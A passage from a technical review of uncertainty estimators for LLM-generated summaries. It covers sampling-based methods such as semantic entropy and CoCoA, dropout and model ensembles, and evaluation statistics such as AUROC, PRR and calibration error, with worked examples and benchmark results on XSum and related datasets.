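where τ controls how strongly the closest summaries dominate. With τ = 1, five summaries that all have a similarity of 0.9 to each other score −2.53, and five with a similarity of 0.2 score −2.03, which means more uncertainty. Semantic entropy would give both groups 1.61 if no two summaries entailed each other. On two summarisation datasets, the new estimator had a higher average PRR than semantic entropy, with lexical similarity second among the text-only methods. Nguyen and colleagues did not study outputs of several sentences, however, and the result still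 depends on the similarity function. If it gives 0.9 to summaries that contradict each other on one figure and 0.2 to summaries that choose different harmless details, the estimator will rank them the wrong way round.

Checking each claim separately works better for longer summaries. *IUQ* (2026), a method for long outputs, first calculates the share of samples that entail each claim. If three of five samples support "A free bus replaces the ferry" and none supports "Repairs will take two months", the claims score 0.6 and 0. IUQ then adjusts each claim's score to account for unfaithful claims earlier in the text.

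Vashurin and colleagues ruled out sampling for single claims because the samples may diverge too much and omit some of the claims. This matters for summaries, where the green funnel might appear in only one of ten samples and score almost the same as an invented detail, even though the document mentions it. A claim with a low share may be false or just unimportant. A reviewer could separate the two by also counting the samples that contradict the claim.

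### Scoring the summary that will be delivered

The scores in the table describe the whole set of samples, but a reader receives one summary. Suppose four of five samples agree and the fifth is unrelated. The degree-matrix score is 0.32 whichever summary the system delivers. The delivered summary's average dissimilarity to the samples is 0.2 if it matches the four and 0.8 if it matches the fifth.

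CoCoA, the method that Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues propose, is built on this second kind of score. The name stands for Confidence and Consistency-based Approaches. For a delivered summary y and samples y₁ to y_K,

CoCoA score = u(y) × (1/K) × Σ (1 − s(y, yᵢ)),

where u(y) is a score for the single summary, such as its negative log-probability, perplexity or mean token entropy. If u(y) is 2 in the example, the CoCoA score is 0.4 for the summary that matches the majority and 1.6 for the one that matches the fifth sample.

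Decision theory gives a reason to score the delivered summary. The Bayes risk of an output is its average loss against the other outputs the model might have written. If any difference counts as a loss of 1, the risk of a summary is one minus its probability. If the loss is dissimilarity, the risk is the average dissimilarity to the samples. Both risks describe a single output, whereas an average over all pairs of samples includes differences between summaries that are not delivered. CoCoA multiplies the dissimilarity by u(y) within the loss. The theory permits this but does not require it, so the case for multiplying depends on test results. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues found that multiplying generally did better than adding the two parts. Replacing the delivered summary's dissimilarity with the average over all pairs also tended to reduce performance, though on BBC articles summarised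 by Mistral 7B the PRR fell only from 0.330 to 0.319.

A drawback of multiplication is that the score is zero whenever the delivered summary agrees with every sample, however improbable its tokens were. The similarity function must also detect the differences that matter, and Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues warn that general-purpose functions can miss subtle errors.

A better choice of samples could improve the scores somewhat. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) argues that random sampling is poorly suited to scoring a particular output, because the alternatives it is compared with should be distinct, probable and stable from run to run. It instead uses beam search, which keeps several of the most likely partial texts at each step and extends them.

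### Dropout and ensembles

Samples from one model show how that model's summaries vary, but a differently trained model might write something else. A deep ensemble approximates this variation between models by training several networks from different random starting points and comparing their predictions. Monte Carlo dropout is a substitute that needs less compute. Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of a network during training, and if it is left on while generating text, each run uses a slightly different network.

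Suppose that M models each give a probability distribution Pₘ for the next token, and let P̄ be the average of these distributions. With H for entropy,

Total uncertainty = H(P̄)

Mutual information = H(P̄) − (1/M) × Σ H(Pₘ)

If two models both give "weeks" and "months" a probability of 0.5 each, total uncertainty is 0.69 and mutual information is 0. If one model gives "weeks" a probability of 1 and the other gives "months" a probability of 1, total uncertainty and mutual information are both 0.69. Mutual information therefore measures only the disagreement between models. In principle this suits summarisation, because a choice between two equally good phrasings doesn't raise the score as long as their probabilities are the same across models.

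He and colleagues benchmarked total uncertainty and a variant called reverse mutual information, each for single tokens and for whole summaries. Reverse mutual information swaps the roles of the average and individual distributions, so it rises sharply when one model gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under the others.

Early work on summaries compared the texts and not the probabilities. Gidiotis and Tsoumakas generated N summaries of each document with dropout switched on and compared them using BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences. *DUAL* (2025) gives their formula:

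BLEU variance = Σ (1 − BLEU(yᵢ, yⱼ))² / (N(N − 1)), summed over all ordered pairs of different summaries

If three summaries have pairwise BLEU scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, the result is 0.11, mostly from the pair with 0.5. Like lexical similarity, the method counts a paraphrase as disagreement. Zablotskaia and colleagues (2023) also evaluated uncertainty estimators for summarisation, using ROUGE as their only measure of quality.

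Gidiotis and Tsoumakas later used BLEU variance to choose which documents people should summarise as training examples. DUAL combines BLEU variance with a check that the chosen documents are varied. *Loss-Based Active Learning for Neural Abstractive Summarization* (2026) reports that choosing by uncertainty alone can favour noisy or uninformative documents. If an organisation used the score to filter summaries, noisy documents could also take up reviewers' time.

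Comparing models no longer requires training them. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) used five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different companies. It defines total uncertainty as one minus the average similarity between the texts of the model under test and those of all five models. Subtracting the model's disagreement with itself leaves the part that comes from differences between models. If a model always writes "two months" and its texts have an average similarity of 0.3 to the whole group's, its disagreement with itself is 0, so its total uncertainty of 0.7 comes entirely from differences between models.

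Hamidieh and colleagues compared ten samples split evenly across the five models with ten from a single model. The mixed samples gave a higher average AUROC on every dataset in the main comparison, but they helped least where many different answers were acceptable. On summaries of BBC articles, disagreement between models predicted summary quality poorly by itself, because the models could write many valid summaries and did well on different articles. When the system withheld the 20% of outputs with the highest total uncertainty, a judge model accepted only 27.3% of the remaining summaries. The judge accepted 26.5% when the system ranked outputs by one model's disagreement with itself, and 22.0% when it used only the difference between models.

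### What the comparisons cost

Generating the extra summaries usually takes most of the time. A clinic that draws ten samples for each of 1,000 summaries has to generate 10,000 more texts. Comparing the summaries takes additional time, especially if an inference model has to process every pair in both directions. An embedding model processes each summary only once. The table shows the work required for one delivered summary.

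| Method | Extra texts | Comparisons | What the user must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical similarity | 10 | 45 | Text |
| Semantic entropy from counts | 10 | Up to 90 entailment checks | Text |
| CoCoA | 10 | 10 | Text and token probabilities |
| BLEU variance with dropout | 10 | 90 | A network that can run with dropout on |
| Five-model ensemble, by probabilities | None, but four more models score the summary | None | Five trained models and their probabilities |
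| Disagreement between five models, two texts each | 10 | Up to 20 | Text from five models |

Vashurin and colleagues rate all the sampling methods in their benchmark as high in computation and low in memory use. Ensembles require repeated computation and storage for several sets of weights.

Some newer methods sample only during training. *Semantic Entropy Probes* trains a small model to predict semantic entropy from the language model's hidden states. CoCoA Light does the same for the dissimilarity part of CoCoA. Its training requires sampled outputs but no quality labels, and afterwards the system generates only the summary it delivers. *SpanUQ* (2026) also learns from many samples, but it scores each claim in one pass and runs 10 to 20 times faster than sampling. All three methods need access to hidden states, and a predictor trained on one kind of document may fail on another.

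Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill in many tokens at once over several steps, producing intermediate drafts along the way. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models*, Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) compare these drafts with the final text instead of generating separate samples. Their adaptation of CoCoA came close to the strongest sampling methods with up to 100 times less extra computation.

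### Errors that every sample repeats

All these estimators rely on the assumption that good outputs resemble the alternatives more than bad outputs do. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues tested this assumption on eight datasets, including two of news summaries, in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025). For the summaries, they generated 30 texts for each of 1,000 documents per dataset, at six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. In all eight datasets, correct outputs were on average more similar than incorrect ones to the other outputs for the same input.

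For summaries, though, "correct" meant a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.2 against the reference. The similarity measure also counted shared words, so the two measures could agree for reasons unrelated to quality. The highest temperatures may have produced texts that were both odd and bad, which would strengthen the pattern. Even with an average difference across a dataset, the wrong version could still be the one that keeps recurring for many individual documents.

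If a model misreads the ferry notice in the same way each time, all its samples will contain the error "two months". The samples then form one cluster, so the semantic entropy is zero and the average dissimilarity in CoCoA is close to zero. Ensemble members trained on the same data may share the misreading, and then both total uncertainty and mutual information are low. Omissions can also go undetected, because if no summary mentions the free bus, the summaries do not differ on that point.

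Adding models from other companies catches some of these errors. Hamidieh and colleagues pooled their datasets, most of them question answering, and looked at the 5% of outputs on which a model disagreed least with itself. Disagreement with the other models was significantly higher for the wrong outputs than for the right ones. But they warn that models with similar training data may make the same mistakes, which the comparison would then miss.

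Text-only methods cannot detect an error that a model repeats in every summary, however many it samples, because they never compare a summary with its source. For example, two notices might differ only in the length of the repairs, which is two weeks in one and two months in the other. If a model writes the same five summaries for both, all giving the length as two months, every text-only score will be the same for both notices, although the summaries are faithful to only one. Token probabilities do depend on the document, but they can be just as high for the misreading. Telling the two cases apart requires checking the summaries against the notices.

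## Grading an estimator

Once every test summary has an uncertainty score and a quality grade, the evaluator compares the two. Five statistics are commonly used for this, and each measures something different.

| Statistic | Question |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation | Do more uncertain summaries tend to be worse? |
| AUROC | How often does a bad summary get a higher uncertainty score than a good one? |
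| Rejection curve | How good are the remaining summaries after the most uncertain ones are removed? |
| Prediction rejection ratio (PRR) | How much of the possible improvement does the estimator achieve over the whole curve? |
| Calibration error | Are 80% of summaries good when the stated confidence is 0.8? |

He and colleagues illustrate PRR with four summaries, which also show how much the statistics can differ. They rescale quality so that the worst summary in the test scores 0 and the best scores 1, and define risk as one minus quality.

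| Summary | Uncertainty | Risk | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 90 | 1 | 0 |
| X | 30 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Y | 40 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Z | 80 | 0 | 1 |

The estimator correctly assigns the highest uncertainty to W, the worst summary. Its mistake is assigning the second highest to Z, the best summary.

### Rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation replaces each value with its rank and measures how closely the two sets of ranks agree. If there are no ties and d is the difference between a summary's two ranks,

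ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)).

The uncertainty ranks of W, X, Y and Z are 4, 1, 2 and 3, and their risk ranks are 4, 2, 3 and 1. The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ is 0.4. Kendall's tau compares pairs instead. Four of the six are in the right order and two in the wrong order, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33.

Ranks discard the size of the differences. The risks of X and Y differ by 0.09 and those of W and Z by 1, but tau gives both pairs the same weight. Vashurin and colleagues object that a rank correlation therefore gives little information about how much quality a user would gain by acting on the scores. Linear correlation, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) lists as a measure for continuous targets, keeps the sizes, but it also depends on the scale of the uncertainty score. For the four summaries, it drops from 0.17 to 0.13 if the evaluator takes logarithms of the uncertainty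 scores, although the ranking stays the same.

The meaning of a correlation also depends on what the uncertainty scores are compared with. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation between a model's predicted uncertainty and the target uncertainty it was trained to reproduce. A high correlation means that the model learned its targets. Only the other two statistics reported, AUROC and calibration error, take into account whether its answers were right.

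### AUROC and the choice of a cut-off

AUROC requires a yes-or-no label for each summary. If annotators have recorded whether each summary contains an unsupported statement, the label already exists. A continuous measure such as ROUGE-L needs a cut-off below which a summary counts as bad, and the AUROC can depend heavily on the cut-off chosen.

| Bad if quality is below | Bad summaries | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
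| 0.3 | W | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | W, Y | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | W, X, Y | 0.33 |

The same four uncertainty scores can look perfect, fairly good or worse than chance, depending on how they are graded. With the cut-off at 0.5, AUROC compares each of W and Y with each of X and Z. One of these four comparisons is between X and Y, whose quality is nearly the same. AUROC never compares X with Z because both count as good, so it does not penalize the estimator for giving Z, the perfect summary, a much higher uncertainty than X, the mediocre one.

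Researchers have chosen different cut-offs for the same measure. Zablotskaia, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *On Uncertainty Calibration and Selective Generation in Probabilistic Neural Summarization*, required a ROUGE-L of 30 out of 100, while Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues required the equivalent of 20 in their test of the consistency hypothesis. Vashurin and colleagues call such choices "quite arbitrary" and point out that they make results from different papers incomparable.

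A fixed cut-off can also be harder to meet on some datasets than on others. Zablotskaia and colleagues counted a summary as good if its ROUGE-1, a measure of shared single words, was above 40. Their baseline model averaged 40.8 on BBC articles but only 26.1 on Reddit stories, so most of the Reddit summaries probably counted as bad. The Reddit results also changed with the measure. With labels from ROUGE-1, Monte Carlo dropout had an AUROC of 70.0% and the baseline 60.3%. With labels from ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, and a cut-off of 15, the figures were 61.3% and 59.9%, so dropout's advantage shrank from about 10 percentage points to about 1. Wrong labels would also add noise to the results.

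Some papers report the area under the precision-recall curve, or PR-AUC, alongside AUROC. Precision is the share of flagged items that are bad, and recall is the share of bad items that the system flags. A PR-AUC is hard to interpret without the share of bad items, because an estimator that guesses at random has a PR-AUC about equal to that share, whereas its AUROC is 0.5 whatever the share is. In the biography test by Vashurin and colleagues, perplexity had a PR-AUC of 0.63 on Russian texts, and claim-conditioned probability had 0.46 on English texts by Mistral 7B. But 58.6% of the Russian claims were unsupported, compared with 20.5% of the English ones, and the AUROC was 0.48 for perplexity and 0.74 for claim-conditioned probability.

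### Rejection curves

A rejection curve grades an estimator without a cut-off between good and bad summaries. The evaluator removes summaries one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, and plots the average quality of the rest after each removal. The evaluator then compares this curve with two others. The oracle curve comes from removing the worst remaining summary each time, and is the best any estimator could achieve. The random curve comes from removing summaries in random order, which leaves the average unchanged in expectation.

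| Share rejected | Estimator | Oracle | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 25% | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| 75% | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

The first rejection removes W, and the estimator does as well as the oracle. The second removes Z, the perfect summary, and nearly all the improvement disappears. This estimator would be ideal for an organisation with enough staff to check a quarter of its summaries, but hardly better than chance for one that could check half. A single number for the whole curve can't show this difference, so it is worth printing the curve and marking the share of summaries to be checked.

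Some papers plot the same information as a risk-coverage curve. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines coverage as the share of inputs that the system does not reject, and selective risk as the average loss on those inputs. If risk is one minus quality, the risk-coverage curve is the rejection curve with both axes reversed.

### Two versions of the prediction rejection ratio

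PRR compares the area under the estimator's curve with the areas for the oracle and for random removal:

PRR = (A_estimator − A_random) / (A_oracle − A_random)

Vashurin and colleagues calculate these areas from the average quality of the summaries kept, as does the original paper on *LM-Polygraph*. Using the mean of the four points as the area gives 0.5648 for the estimator, 0.7410 for the oracle and 0.5075 for random removal. PRR is then 0.0573/0.2335, or 0.25.

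He and colleagues print a different formula. They sort the summaries from least to most uncertain and keep a running total of the risks, without dividing by the number of summaries:

| Order | Risks | Running totals | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator (X, Y, Z, W) | 0.44, 0.53, 0, 1 | 0.44, 0.97, 0.97, 1.97 | 1.0875 |
| Oracle (Z, X, Y, W) | 0, 0.44, 0.53, 1 | 0, 0.44, 0.97, 1.97 | 0.8450 |
| Random, on average | 0.4925 each | 0.4925, 0.985, 1.4775, 1.97 | 1.2313 |

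A lower mean is better here, so both differences in the formula are negative. PRR is (1.0875 − 1.2313)/(0.8450 − 1.2313), or 0.37.

The running total measures how much bad material gets through, while the average measures how good the delivered summaries are. Dividing by the number kept also gives much more weight to the summaries with the lowest uncertainty, because they remain when few others do. In a test of 1,000 summaries, the summary with the lowest uncertainty has about eleven times the weight of the one ranked 500th in the average, but only twice its weight in the running total.

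*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) considers the heavier weighting of confident failures excessive. It recommends an area based on the total risk, partly because that area has a direct relationship to AUROC. The same is true of the running-total PRR. If every risk is either 0 or 1,

PRR = 2 × AUROC − 1.

With the cut-off at 0.5, for instance, the four summaries have an AUROC of 0.75 and a running-total PRR of 0.5. With continuous grades, this version of PRR extends AUROC by accounting for how much summaries differ in quality, and it needs no cut-off. It is therefore the better choice when the concern is the total harm from unread summaries. The average-quality version suits a user who wants to know the quality of the summaries readers will typically receive.

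An estimator can even do worse than chance under one version but not under another. Suppose the least and most uncertain of four summaries are worthless and the other two are perfect. The running-total PRR is then 0, the same as chance, and the average-quality PRR is −0.29.

They also have different lower limits. The lowest possible PRR is exactly −1, which is the score for the reverse of the oracle's order. In a running total over N summaries, the first risk counts N times, the second N − 1 times and the last once. Reversing the order reverses these counts, so every risk counts N + 1 times over the two orders together. An order and its reverse therefore lie equally far from the random average, on opposite sides. For the four summaries, the oracle's order has a mean of 0.8450 and its reverse has a mean of 1.6175, each 0.386 away from the random average of 1.2313.

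Average-quality PRR has no such symmetry. The worst order of the four summaries scores −1.01, and the lower limit falls further when bad summaries are rare. The worst order scores −1.44 with three perfect summaries and a worthless one, and about −6.5 with one worthless summary among 1,000. *LM-Polygraph* reports a PRR of −1.93 for pointwise mutual information on a question-answering dataset.

He and colleagues report two values below −1. One is −1.0973, for P(True) on Llama 2's summaries of BBC articles, with coherence as the quality measure. The other is −1.1169, for the sum of Laplacian eigenvalues, compared with human annotations of opinions stated as fact. The printed formula cannot have produced these values. He and colleagues estimate the random average from 1,000 shuffles, but this would move the lower limit by less than 0.01 on a test set of 11,334 BBC articles. The error is larger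 in the second test, which had only 100 summaries, but a shift of 0.12 would still be very unlikely. They took their estimators from the LM-Polygraph framework, so they may also have used its version of PRR. Their results can still be used to compare estimators, but readers should not treat them as running-total values or convert them to AUROC.

PRR also depends on the range of rejection rates. Vashurin and colleagues label their result tables "PRR 50%", which suggests that they measured the area only up to a rejection rate of 50%. For the four summaries, stopping there raises the average-quality PRR from 0.25 to 0.40. The limit is sensible because few organisations would withhold more than half their summaries, but it is another reason two papers might report different PRRs for the same scores. Anyone who publishes a PRR should state the formula and the range, and preferably release the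 scores and grades so that others can recompute it.

### Calibration error

The statistics so far depend only on the order of the uncertainty scores, apart from linear correlation. Calibration concerns their values. To measure it, the evaluator needs a confidence between 0 and 1, often one minus a rescaled uncertainty score, and usually a yes-or-no label. The expected calibration error sorts the outputs into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

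ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average confidence in bin b − share of good outputs in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of outputs in bin b. Suppose that a model gives ten summaries a confidence of 0.9, of which seven are good, and gives ten others a confidence of 0.5, of which six are good. The gaps are 0.2 and 0.1, so the error is 0.15.

The formula treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike, although overconfidence is usually worse for a clinic. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* lists a less common measure that counts only overconfidence. It is the share of wrong outputs with a confidence above a fixed level such as 80%. The paper also lists the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the confidence and a label of 1 for good and 0 for bad. The Brier score rewards an estimator for telling good outputs from bad ones as well as for calibration. If 80% of summaries are good, a constant confidence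 of 0.8 has a calibration error of 0 but a Brier score of 0.16. An estimator that gave 1 to every good summary and 0 to every bad one would score 0 on both.

### An early benchmark with small models

Zablotskaia and colleagues applied several of these statistics to models that are now mainly of historical interest. They fine-tuned T5-base, a 220-million-parameter network, on three datasets. XSum pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries that paraphrase heavily. The CNN and Daily Mail articles have bullet-point summaries that stay closer to the original wording, and the Reddit stories have summaries written by the people who posted them, in many styles and lengths.

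The study compared a baseline of a single ordinary model with Monte Carlo dropout using ten runs, a deep ensemble of ten models, and a less resource-intensive ensemble whose members share most of their parameters. A fourth method, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), changes the last layer so that its probabilities can reflect how far a document is from the training data. The study also combined SNGP with dropout and with the deep ensemble. For every method, it based confidence in a summary on the average log-probability of the summary's tokens.

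On XSum, the baseline's calibration error was 0.0027 for whole summaries and 0.589 for single tokens. Neither figure is a good measure of summary quality, because the study defined accuracy as an exact match with the reference.

Almost no summary matches its reference word for word, so accuracy on whole summaries is close to zero. The probability a model assigns to a whole summary is also close to zero. For example, it is about 0.001 for thirty tokens with a probability of 0.8 each. Calibration error, the gap between the two, is therefore small whether the summaries are faithful or invented. A program that gave every summary a confidence of 0 might have an even lower calibration error, equal to the share of exact matches.

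The figure for tokens has the opposite problem. A model may be right to give a high probability to "halted" where the reference has "stopped", but the calculation counts "halted" as an error. If the software compares tokens position by position, one extra word near the start can make every later token count as wrong. Much of the 0.589 may therefore reflect the many acceptable ways to write a summary rather than overconfidence.

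Zablotskaia and colleagues conclude that the probabilistic methods had a consistently positive effect, but their results don't fully support this. Averaged over the datasets, the calibration error for tokens was 0.605 for the baseline, 0.606 for the deep ensemble and 0.476 for dropout. Dropout also lowered ROUGE-1 on all three datasets, most of all on Reddit, where it fell from 26.1 to 24.3. The researchers warn against using dropout on difficult material that a single model handles poorly. However, dropout also had the highest AUROC on Reddit when the labels were based on ROUGE-1, which means it was the best method there for identifying bad summaries.

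The study's abstention curves are rejection curves with ROUGE as the quality measure. Among single models, SNGP with dropout generally had the highest curve on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. On XSum and Reddit, it had the highest curve only after the system withheld more than 60% of the summaries, which would rarely be practical. Combining several models helped on those two datasets but not on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. Zablotskaia and colleagues suggest that a single model was already fairly well calibrated on this easier task, so averaging several models may have made the predictions underconfident.

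A higher curve here can mean better summaries, better uncertainty scores or both, because each method generated its own summaries. On XSum, the ensemble with SNGP had a ROUGE-1 of 42.1 before any rejection, compared with 40.8 for the baseline, so its curve started higher. PRR removes the difference in starting level by comparing each method with random removal of its own summaries. To compare estimators alone, an evaluator should apply them all to the same set of summaries.

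### Calibrating to expected quality

Summaries are rarely just right or wrong, so Vashurin and colleagues calibrate confidence to expected quality instead of the probability of being correct. A confidence of 0.7 means summaries with similar uncertainty scores had an average quality of 0.7. This requires a calibration set, separate from the test set, in which every summary has an uncertainty score and a quality grade.

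One method divides the calibration set into bins by uncertainty and uses the average quality in each bin as the confidence. The averages need not fall as uncertainty rises, however, so the conversion can change the ranking. Isotonic regression prevents this by fitting the closest curve that never rises. Suppose that five calibration summaries, from the least to the most uncertain, have quality grades of 0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The second and third are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average:

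| Uncertainty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed quality | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Centred isotonic regression | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Ordinary isotonic regression creates a tie between the second and third summaries. Vashurin and colleagues use a centred version, which assigns 0.75 to the midpoint of the tied stretch, where uncertainty is 2.5, and draws straight lines from there to the neighbouring points. Confidence then falls steadily as uncertainty rises, which preserves the original ranking.

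In a test on 23 estimators, binning and isotonic regression gave a lower calibration error (the mean squared error between confidence and quality) than simple rescaling for almost every estimator. Isotonic regression changed PRR by at most 0.001 for 22 of the 23 and by 0.031 for the other, but binning lowered the PRR of the number of semantic sets by 0.375 and raised that of P(True) by 0.784. Binning can reverse a ranking that is worse than chance, as P(True)'s often was, because a bin with high uncertainty and good outputs receives a high confidence. The gain carries over to new documents only if the score is wrong in the same direction on them, which is risky to rely on.

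Converting the scores without changing their order can improve calibration, but it does not change AUROC or PRR. If uncertainty is unrelated to quality, isotonic regression makes a useless estimator well calibrated by predicting close to the average quality for every summary.

A low mean squared error can also come from low variation in quality. Stable LM's summaries of BBC articles averaged only 0.03 out of 1 on AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual agreement between two texts. A constant confidence of 0.03 would have a mean squared error of at most 0.029 on these summaries. An evaluator should therefore report the error of a constant prediction for comparison.

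*Uncertainty in Language Models* (2024) proposes rank-calibration, which requires average quality to fall as uncertainty rises but places no condition on the scale of the score. This makes it useful for comparing estimators with different ranges, but it does not guarantee a useful ranking of individual summaries. If 81 of 100 summaries with low uncertainty are good and 79 of 100 with high uncertainty are good, the averages are in the order rank-calibration requires, but the AUROC is only 0.52.

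A confidence calibrated to expected quality also depends on how quality is measured. The Stable LM summaries that averaged 0.03 on AlignScore averaged 0.21 on ROUGE-L, so a well-calibrated confidence for a typical summary would be about 0.03 or 0.21, depending on the measure. A doctor who saw either number beside a patient summary might mistake it for the chance that the summary is correct.

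## Choosing the documents and models to test on

An estimator's PRR also depends on which model wrote the summaries and which documents it summarised. On one dataset of BBC articles, published PRRs for sequence probability range from −0.15 to 0.46, even though all the studies report using AlignScore to measure quality. To apply such a result to other documents, a reader has to find out what causes the differences.

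### The usual datasets

XSum uses the opening sentence of each BBC article as the reference summary and gives the model only the rest of the article. Any fact that appears only in the opening sentence is therefore in the reference but not in the document. If the opening sentence of a ferry report gives the number of daily passengers and the rest of the article doesn't, a faithful summary cannot include the number. Comparing summaries with the reference then penalises the faithful summary and rewards a summary with a number that the model guessed correctly or memorised in training.

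Because the CNN and Daily Mail reference summaries stay close to the articles' wording, a model can do well by copying sentences. Copying rarely introduces false statements, so the model's summaries may contain few factual errors for an estimator to detect.

SAMSum consists of chat conversations that linguists wrote for the dataset, each with a short third-person summary. A model can't fill gaps from its knowledge of the news, because the events are invented. But the conversations are shorter and tidier than real consultations or meetings, and the test set has only 819 conversations.

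AESLC is a collection of emails from the energy company Enron, with their subject lines as the reference summaries. A good subject line is meant to leave out most of the email, and one like "Friday's meeting" contains almost nothing that could be false, so results on subject lines are weak evidence about paragraph-long summaries. He et al. used these emails in the test where whether the PRR was positive or negative depended on the quality measure.

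Vazhentsev and colleagues ran the same estimators on three of these datasets and on question answering, using Gemma 7B throughout. These are some of the PRRs with AlignScore as the quality measure:

| Estimator | XSum | SAMSum | CNN/DailyMail | TriviaQA (short answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | −0.116 | 0.177 | 0.043 | 0.805 |
| Perplexity | −0.179 | 0.291 | −0.012 | 0.791 |
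| Semantic entropy | 0.001 | 0.195 | 0.082 | 0.745 |
| Degree matrix | 0.060 | 0.161 | 0.088 | 0.770 |

Perplexity is the best of the four on SAMSum and the worst on both news datasets, XSum and CNN/DailyMail, so a paper that tested on only one dataset could recommend or dismiss it depending on which one it used. On CNN/DailyMail, none of the 16 estimators in the study had a PRR above 0.103.

### The LM-Polygraph benchmark

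The largest comparison of estimators on XSum is the LM-Polygraph benchmark, whose journal version appeared in 2025. In the part that includes XSum, Vashurin and colleagues tested two base models, Stable LM 2 12B and Mistral 7B v0.2, on that dataset, four question-answering datasets and two translation datasets. Base models have learned to continue text but have not been trained further to follow instructions. The XSum test used 2,000 articles and a prompt without worked examples. XSum articles average 544 tokens, and their reference summaries average 30.

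The table shows PRRs on XSum, with each summary graded against the reference by ROUGE-L and by AlignScore.

| Estimator | Stable LM, ROUGE-L | Stable LM, AlignScore | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | −0.24 | −0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Perplexity | 0.20 | 0.02 | −0.19 | −0.15 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.00 | −0.41 | 0.07 | −0.33 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.09 | 0.06 |
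| Conditional PMI | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Degree matrix, by entailment | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Lexical similarity, by ROUGE-L | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.28 |

Vashurin and colleagues conclude that methods based on several samples do best on summaries, while most probability-based methods perform at chance or worse. The AlignScore results support this, but with ROUGE-L, conditional PMI is far ahead for both models. The researchers attribute its lead to the limitations of ROUGE-L.

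The low quality of the summaries also limits what the test can show. Their average AlignScore was 0.03 for Stable LM and 0.07 for Mistral. If every summary had scored either 0 or 1, only 60 of Stable LM's 2,000 summaries and 140 of Mistral's would have been good. The test therefore measured how well the estimators could pick out a few summaries that matched the reference among many that did not, whereas a clinic wants to find the few unacceptable summaries among mostly acceptable ones.

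### From question answering to summaries

Most tests of uncertainty estimators use question answering, and their results carry over poorly to summarization. In the LM-Polygraph benchmark, sequence probability and claim-conditioned probability had or tied for the highest average PRR on question answering, at 0.43 for Stable LM and 0.48 for Mistral. On XSum summaries scored with AlignScore, neither method's PRR exceeded 0.06. The degree matrix still ranked near the top, but its PRR fell from 0.63 and 0.67 on TriviaQA to 0.30 on XSum for both models.

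Vashurin and colleagues also grouped the outputs by length, pooling all the datasets and both models:

| Output length in characters | Sequence probability | Semantic entropy | Degree matrix, by entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
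| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

Sequence probability falls from 0.71 on the shortest outputs to 0.26 on the longest. Some decline is expected because a longer output can be worded in many ways, which split the model's probability, while a multiple-choice answer such as "B" has almost no alternative wording.

However, length and task change together in this table. The shortest outputs include the multiple-choice letters, while the longer groups mix translations, worked solutions to maths problems and summaries. The degree matrix reaches 0.78 for outputs of 139 to 210 characters, yet its PRR was at most 0.34 on any of the maths, translation and summary datasets separately. (The maths result used accuracy, and the others AlignScore.)

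Differences between tasks probably account for much of this gap. Translations had an average AlignScore between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.03 and 0.07 for summaries. An estimator can therefore get a high PRR on the mixture just by giving summaries higher uncertainty than translations. Distance scores had a similar advantage when Ren and colleagues pooled familiar and unfamiliar documents.

So the figure of 0.26 does not predict performance on long summaries. On XSum alone, sequence probability had PRRs of −0.09 and 0.06, although the pooled figure is 0.54 for the length group that would include the average XSum reference, at roughly 130 characters. An evaluator choosing an estimator for summaries should look for results on summaries alone, preferably reported separately for each dataset.

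More recent results also show a large drop from short answers to summaries. In their 2026 study of diffusion language models, Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues tested LLaDA-1.5, an instruction-tuned model. The degree matrix's PRR fell from 0.59 on TriviaQA to 0.21 on XSum and 0.19 on SAMSum. Sequence probability was close to chance on all three, at 0.05, −0.07 and 0.11. This second result is weak evidence about ordinary language models, because the usual formula for sequence probability does not fit diffusion models.

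### Why CoCoA's results on XSum look so different

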